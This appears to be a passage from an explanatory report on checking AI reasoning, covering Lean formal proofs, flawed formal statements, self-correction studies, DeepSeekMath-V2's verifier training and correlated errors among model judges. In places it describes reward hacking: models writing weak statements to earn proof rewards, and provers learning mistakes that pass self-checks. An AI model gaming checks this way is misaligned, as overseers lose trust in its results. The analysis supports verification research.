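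Two technical risks remain. The kernel might have a bug, so it helps to run the proof through a second, independently written checker. A public benchmark of such checkers launched in 2026, according to Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. The proof might also rely on an extra axiom, since a Lean file can declare anything to be an axiom, including the conclusion. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so anyone who checks that list can easily find an extra one.

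### Results from late 2026

In October 2026, a model at OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture says that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had proved only up to dimension three. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day.

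OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, covers two other results. One refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and also has a Lean proof. The other concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI asked experts, including a Nobel laureate in physics, to review that result.

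On November 30, Anthropic published four papers, with proofs in Lean, on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time on certain lattice problems grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than anyone had thought possible.

Formal proofs still cover only some of what models produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results OpenAI released on October 6, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's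 website, notes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

A user who accepted only answers with a Lean proof would have kept about 156 of the 372 results (42%), or 4% of the problems attempted. That 4% is remarkable because these were open research problems. It also reflects the usual limitation of a strict verifier, which can't confirm a right answer that has no proof.

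### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means the same as the original question.

Take the ternary Goldbach conjecture: every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. For example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Here is a much shorter attempt:

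```lean
theorem goldbach3 (n : Nat) (odd : n % 2 = 1) (big : n > 5) :
    ∃ p q r : Nat, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ r.Prime) → n = p + q + r :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, fun h => absurd h.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The second line has a mistake that is easy to miss, because all the expected parts are there: an odd number above 5, three numbers *p*, *q* and *r*, the condition that all three are prime, and the sum. The arrow means "if... then", so the theorem only requires three numbers that add up to *n* *if* they are all prime. The proof uses 0 for all three. Zero isn't prime, so the condition fails and the "if... then" claim holds automatically. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, and it would accept a similar one for any *n*.

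Replacing the arrow with ∧, the symbol for "and", gives the real conjecture. One character therefore separates a one-line proof from a 500-page one. (The real version now has a formal proof as well, completed by November 10, 2026.)

A mistake can also be in a definition, where it is harder to see. Suppose a project defines a prime as a number *p* of at least 2 that has no divisor *d* greater than 1 with *d* × *d* < *p*. The < should be ≤, but the definition still resembles the familiar shortcut of testing divisors only up to the square root. Under this definition, 4 and 9 count as primes, and 15 = 9 + 4 + 2 counts as a sum of three primes. A theorem that looks correct but uses this definition proves slightly less than it appears to.

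A formal statement is sometimes accurate but narrower than the claims people attach to it. In December 2026, for example, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. A single exception refutes the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof of one. The six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but the theorem in the public Lean build, as described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), does not cover that claim.

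The lattice results led to a larger misunderstanding, with news coverage describing the work as cracking advanced encryption. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post by Richard DeMillo, points out that a theoretically faster method isn't a practical attack, and that formal correctness doesn't make the Lean theorems equivalent to every published claim.

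The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains the gap. For one family of lattice problems, the running time of the new algorithm grows roughly like

*n*^(log *n*),

where *n* measures the size of each structured component. This is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected, but it concerns what happens as *n* increases. The US standards keep *n* at 256 and add security by using more components, which raises the cost of the attack in another way. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest version of the standards. Whether current encryption is safe depends on estimates like this one, which a theorem about growth leaves open.

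### Who checks the translation?

Models now write most translations into Lean, a task called autoformalization. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was "riddled with errors", according to Quanta Magazine. In September, experts accepted Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken 11 days. By November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. Experts were also satisfied with a series of translations by the startup Axiom Math. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

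These successes are good evidence that models can translate very long proofs, but weaker evidence about new questions. Mathematicians know exactly what Fermat's Last Theorem should state, and many of them looked at the formal statement. By contrast, four days after OpenAI released its October results, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

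Checking the translation takes much less reading than checking the proofs. In one OpenAI release of ten results, a file lists the twelve main theorems, where to find each and which axioms it uses. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* observes, a reader can therefore check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed the results but peer review had not begun.

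Twelve statements may still depend on hundreds of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built Lean Atlas, a tool that finds which parts of a project can affect the meaning of its main theorems. A person checking that meaning can skip everything else, including lemmas that appear only inside proofs. The last column of the table applies their average reductions to an imaginary project with 1,000 definitions and theorems.

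| Project | Share a reader can skip | Left to read out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects consisting mostly of proofs | 94–99% | 10–60 |
| PhysLib, a physics library | 69.0% | 310 |
| Six theorems from a project on Fermat's Last Theorem | 59.8% | 402 |
| XMSS, a digital signature scheme | 27.3% | 727 |

The tool helps most when the hard part of a project is the proofs, and least when it is describing the subject accurately, because people then still have to read most of the project.

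A low rate of translation errors can also be misleading, because a statement that is accidentally too weak is easier to prove. Suppose a model translates 1,000 hard questions, 950 of them faithfully and 50 in a form that is too weak. If it then proves 10% of the faithful statements and 80% of the weak ones, it produces 95 proofs that answer the original questions and 40 that don't. Only 5% of the translations were wrong, but about 30% of the accepted proofs don't answer the question.

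Training could make weak formal statements more common. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded solely for proofs the kernel accepts, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write weak statements. This is reward hacking, and it can happen even if the proof checker makes no mistakes. The obvious precaution is to have somebody else write or approve the statement, and to settle it before the model starts looking for a proof.

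DeMillo's blog argues more broadly that treating machine-checked proofs as beyond question bypasses the human scrutiny that makes mathematics reliable. That seems too pessimistic about the steps of a proof, which the kernel checks better than any referee, but right about statements and definitions. Debate might be a good way to check those, because a critic who thinks a translation is wrong can often show it with one case. For the faulty Goldbach theorem, the critic could point out that the same proof works for *n* = 1, which is not the sum of three primes.

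### Programs that meet their specification

The same method can show that a program is correct. The statement to prove is then that the program meets its specification, which describes what it must do for every possible input. If the specification is complete, a proof is a much stronger guarantee than tests, which cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

Sorting a list of numbers shows how easily a specification leaves out a requirement. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those in the row above.

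| Requirement | A program that meets everything so far | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Always return an empty list | (nothing) |
| It is as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only numbers from the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | Sort the list | 1, 3, 3 |

A model could prove any of the first three programs correct, and the kernel would accept the proof. Only the last specification requires the program to sort. It sets no limit on running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand numbers could satisfy it.

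Most software is harder to specify than sorting because many details matter and a well-known one-line statement can rarely capture them. In one example from the earlier table, XMSS, people would have to read almost three quarters of the project to know what its theorems mean. The problem is also old. DeMillo recalls that in the 1980s, claims about formal verification in NASA's SIFT project were exaggerated until an independent review exposed the gaps.

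One can test a specification by checking whether it accepts wrong outputs. If it accepts 3, 3, 3 as a sorted version of 3, 1, 3, it is missing a requirement. A second model could earn a reward for each output it finds that meets the specification but not the user's request. Somebody must still be able to recognize the failure, which is easy for a short list but harder for a payroll system.

### Checking ordinary answers in Lean

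Most people who ask a model a mathematical question want an answer in ordinary language. A developer can still use Lean behind the scenes by translating the model's steps and trying to prove each one. In the earlier problem about a chest of gems, there are 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The translated calculation is

175 + (175 − 35) + 2 × (175 − 35) = 595,

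and the kernel accepts it. If the model had added wrongly and written 585, the kernel would have caught the slip. But if it had misread "fewer" as "more", it would have written

175 + (175 + 35) + 2 × (175 + 35) = 805,

which is also correct arithmetic. Checking steps in this way catches errors of calculation and logic, while errors of reading pass through.

Lean's conventions can hide a third kind of error. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 35 − 175 equals 0. If the translation writes 35 − 175 instead of 175 − 35, the chest contains no rubies or emeralds, and the kernel accepts a proof that the total is 175.

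A failed attempt to prove a step is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the step may be true but too hard for the model to prove. Trying to prove the step's negation as well helps to separate these cases, since a proof of the negation shows that the translated step is false. Many steps will still remain undecided. If the system can translate and prove 90% of true steps, and its failures are independent, it will confirm every step in only 35% of correct 10-step answers and 12% of correct 20-step answers.

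Lean can also help to choose among several answers. The developer samples, say, eight answers, translates each into a formal claim that the answer is correct, and keeps one that the system can prove. If it can't prove any of them, the developer uses the most common answer, as usual. It's better to translate the question once and swap in each answer than to translate each claim from scratch, because a wrong answer could otherwise be chosen if its own version of the question happened to be too weak.

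The gain in accuracy depends on how many questions Lean can settle. Suppose it settles 40 out of 100 and gets 39 of them right, while a vote would have got 33 of the same 40 right. Overall accuracy rises by six percentage points, and the other 60 answers are as reliable as before.

### Questions about the world

Many questions can't be settled by formal proof alone. Lean can't establish who was president in 2006, whether a drug works or whether a contract clause is fair, because the answers depend on records, measurements or people's judgment. Someone could add "the drug works" to a Lean file as an axiom, but the proof would then only repeat that assumption.

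A proof can still show that an answer follows from stated premises. Suppose a benefit is available to people who earn less than $20,000 a year and have lived in the city for at least five years. A model says that an applicant qualifies, and lists an income of $18,500 and six years of residence as its premises. The kernel can confirm that this conclusion follows from the premises and the rule. Somebody must still check the income, the residence and the wording of the rule, but not the reasoning. This saves no work when the rule has two conditions, but it could save a great deal with a tax code that has hundreds of exceptions.

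The premises must also be consistent. If one premise is that the applicant has lived in the city continuously since 2019 and another is that they first moved there in 2023, the model could prove both that the applicant qualifies and that they don't, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. A developer can check for this by asking the model to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. If the model finds one, the proof is worthless, but the premises may be inconsistent even if it doesn't.

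A chain of strict deductions that needs every premise is also fragile. If a conclusion needs 20 premises and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 20 are right only about 82% of the time. A better formal argument would include redundancy, for example by proving that the conclusion holds if any 15 of 20 measurements are accurate.

A proof can't help with judgments that people make from experience and can't justify step by step, because there are no premises to list.

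## Can a model reliably check its own informal reasoning?

Most of the reasoning that models produce is in ordinary language, where no program can check each step. The easiest alternative is to ask a model to act as the verifier and judge whether the reasoning is sound. This can be the prover, meaning the model that wrote the reasoning, or a similar model. The only evidence that the reasoning is sound is then the verifier's judgment.

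### From failed corrections to reasoning models

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. Accuracy usually fell. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of grade-school math problems at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. The models couldn't identify their wrong answers, so asking them to look for problems often led them to abandon correct answers.

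Huang and colleagues traced the gains from self-correction reported in earlier studies to flaws in the experiments. Some studies used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Another put instructions in the review prompt that were missing from the first prompt. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

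Models failed to correct their own mistakes partly out of habit. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to recover when the mistake appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap. But many of these planted mistakes were easy to spot. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them, so a reminder to look again would probably fix few real errors.

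Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often check themselves without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate check by the same model added very little, perhaps because the first answer already included a check.

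The 2023 result no longer holds in general. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that the pooled scores of five newer models rose on every set of tasks when the models reviewed their answers. The gains were largest on satisfiability puzzles, where the model must find true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. A proposed solution to these puzzles is easy to check, as with a sudoku. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results on these puzzles with its results on expert-level exam questions.

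| | Right at first | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability puzzles | 60.7% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 82.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

On the exam, the model replaced half of its right answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because so few of its answers were right at first. By the formula given earlier for discussion, revising at these rates would raise accuracy only if it started below about 26% on the exam or about 99% on the puzzles. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with a vote among several answers, which might have raised accuracy as much with the same compute.

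### DeepSeekMath-V2

A model can also learn to check itself through training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this at the Chinese developer DeepSeek for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work well for proofs, because many have no final answer and a flawed argument can still end in the right one. They trained a model for each of three roles:

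1. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and grades it. Experts had graded a set of proofs as complete (1), sound with minor errors or omissions (0.5) or fatally flawed (0), and the verifier earned more the closer its grade was to theirs.
2. The meta-verifier checks the verifier's criticisms. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for made-up reasons. Experts graded a set of critiques, and the meta-verifier learned from them to judge whether the problems were real and justified the grade. Its judgment then became part of the verifier's reward.
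3. The prover writes a proof, followed by an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format.

Adding the meta-verifier raised the average quality score of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with the meta-verifier itself doing the scoring. The verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

The prover needed its own training in self-assessment. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward for a properly formatted response was therefore

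0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s* is the verifier's grade for the proof, *s*′ is the prover's own grade, and *m* is the quality of the self-assessment, from 0 to 1. The table takes *m* as 1.

| Verifier's grade | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Complete | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
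| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

If the verifier sees a flaw in a proof, the prover always earns a higher reward for admitting the flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher one for fixing it. But the reward is for agreeing with the verifier, so it favors honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and grades the proof as complete, a prover that also calls it complete earns 1.00, while one that admits the flaw earns at most 0.76.

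As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded examples to keep finding them. Shao and colleagues automated most of this grading. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every complaint. A proof got a low grade if the meta-verifier confirmed enough complaints and the top grade if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these automated grades entirely replaced the experts' grades. Shao and colleagues report that the two agreed well, but they give no figures. If every check missed a flaw, the flawed proof would have entered the training data with the top grade.

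For the hardest problems, the final model acted as both prover and verifier. It wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best ones using the criticisms. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the results.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
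| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually found the real flaws in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a trained model can check its own competition proofs, although it covers only 24 problems. It doesn't show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed, because Shao and colleagues don't report results for a model trained without that reward.

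Li and colleagues describe this training as debate-like because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. The verifier resembles a debate critic, and the meta-verifier guards against the kind of bluffing Kenton and colleagues saw from their critics. But the verifier earned its reward by grading accurately, so it gained nothing by attacking a good proof or by finding a flaw the experts had missed. A debate critic would have a reason to look for such flaws. The method also started from experts who could grade the proofs, while debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can grade.

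### How much a check can add

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and its check accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The check then accepts 76 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so about 93% of the accepted answers are right. The table compares this check with others.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
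|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 76 | 6 | 93% |
| One check that shares the model's blind spots and passes 80% of wrong answers | 76 | 16 | 83% |
| Three independent checks, all of which must pass | 68.6 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Three checks, all fooled by the same tenth of the wrong answers | 68.6 | 2.2 | 97% |

In the last row, each check still passes 30% of wrong answers, but the checks share some of their errors, so two wrong answers pass every check. Adding more checks wouldn't help, because those two would remain and each extra check would reject another 5% of the right answers.

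*Theoria* (2026) reports a real case close to the first row. A model with web search was right on 155 of 185 problems (83.8%). An informal checker certified 105 of its answers, of which 92.4% were right. It declined to certify the other 80, although 58 of them (72.5%) were right. Certified answers were therefore more likely to be right than uncertified ones, but most uncertified answers were right too.

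The same check is much less useful on harder questions. If the model is right on only 5 questions out of 100, a check with the rates in the first row accepts about 5 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so only 14% of accepted answers are right. Something like this happened when Feng, Trinh and colleagues used an AI system to attempt 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Gemini checked candidate solutions in ordinary language before experts saw them. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the system put forward 212 solutions, of which experts could grade 200. They found 137 wrong and 63 correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 of those 63 were correct as the problem was meant.

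A stricter check did better in *QED* (2026), where GPT-5.5 wrote 214 proofs for research problems and checked them through separate agents, so that the verifier wouldn't pick up the prover's circular reasoning. The verifier accepted 17 proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. That is impressive for a model checking itself, but 17 cases are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 16%, and the count doesn't show how many good proofs the verifier rejected.

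### How often models make the same mistakes

The 99% in the table depends on the checks being independent, which we can't assume when one model does them all. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied how checks fail on human-graded competition proofs. Sometimes the verifier repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Other times it filled in a missing argument and accepted the proof without mentioning the gap. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%, averaging its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

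Some of these failures are lapses that different instructions can prevent. With the strictest of 12 specialized prompts, gpt-oss-120B found 108 of 140 errors, and across all 12 it found nearly all of them. Prompts that strict also reject many good proofs, so Naik and colleagues combined 12 checks and accepted a proof if at least eight passed it. This raised the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs. Varied instructions can therefore make one model's checks more independent, though they can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

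Different models also share many errors, so using a different model as the checker may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

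Agreement among models is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

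*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checkers each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 9% of them. Gorbett and colleagues, using one kind of classifier on the models' internal activations, measured an average correlation (ρ) of 0.36 within model families, which would raise the figure to 16.6%. Across families the correlation was 0.26, as in the last row of the table of checks, which would give 14.5%. Mixing families made even less difference in their actual data, where both checkers accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same one. With a second kind of classifier, mixing families brought no benefit. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to pick an accurate checker than one from another family.

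A developer can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so this check misses the errors.

### Do models favor their own answers?

A judge might also prefer its own work because it recognizes it. Many studies have reported such a bias, but most of it seems to have another cause. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier experiments in which a judge compared its own answer with a better one. When they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained. Llama 4 Scout, for example, favored its own wrong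 answers to reading questions 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more than it favored another model's wrong answers. The judge was mostly uncertain on questions it had already got wrong. A smaller real bias remained in about half of the experiments.

Hiding who wrote an answer would do little to fix self-checking, because the misconception that produced a wrong answer can also make it look right. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Reasoning training made Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Checking across families helped most in these tests, which is a more favorable result than Gorbett and colleagues got. But the two studies measured different things, since Lu and colleagues had one model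 check another model's solutions, while Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims.

### Why a good record is not soundness

Soundness holds against every prover, but a self-check's error rate is only an average over the answers a particular model wrote. In the first row of the table of checks, 30% of wrong answers pass. If training rewards the model for passing, it may learn to make only mistakes that pass. The check would then accept 76 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, so accepted answers would be right 79% of the time, slightly less often than with no check.

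Repeating a check also guarantees less when the checker is a model. Each run of the random multiplication test described earlier catches a false claim at least half the time, whatever the prover does, so each extra run at least halves the chance of missing it. Running a model 64 times can vary its reasoning, but a misconception from its training can recur in every run. The 64 passes in DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore put no limit on how often a false proof could get through. A developer can estimate that rate by having experts grade a sample of accepted proofs, but the estimate may no longer hold after the prover is trained further to pass the check.
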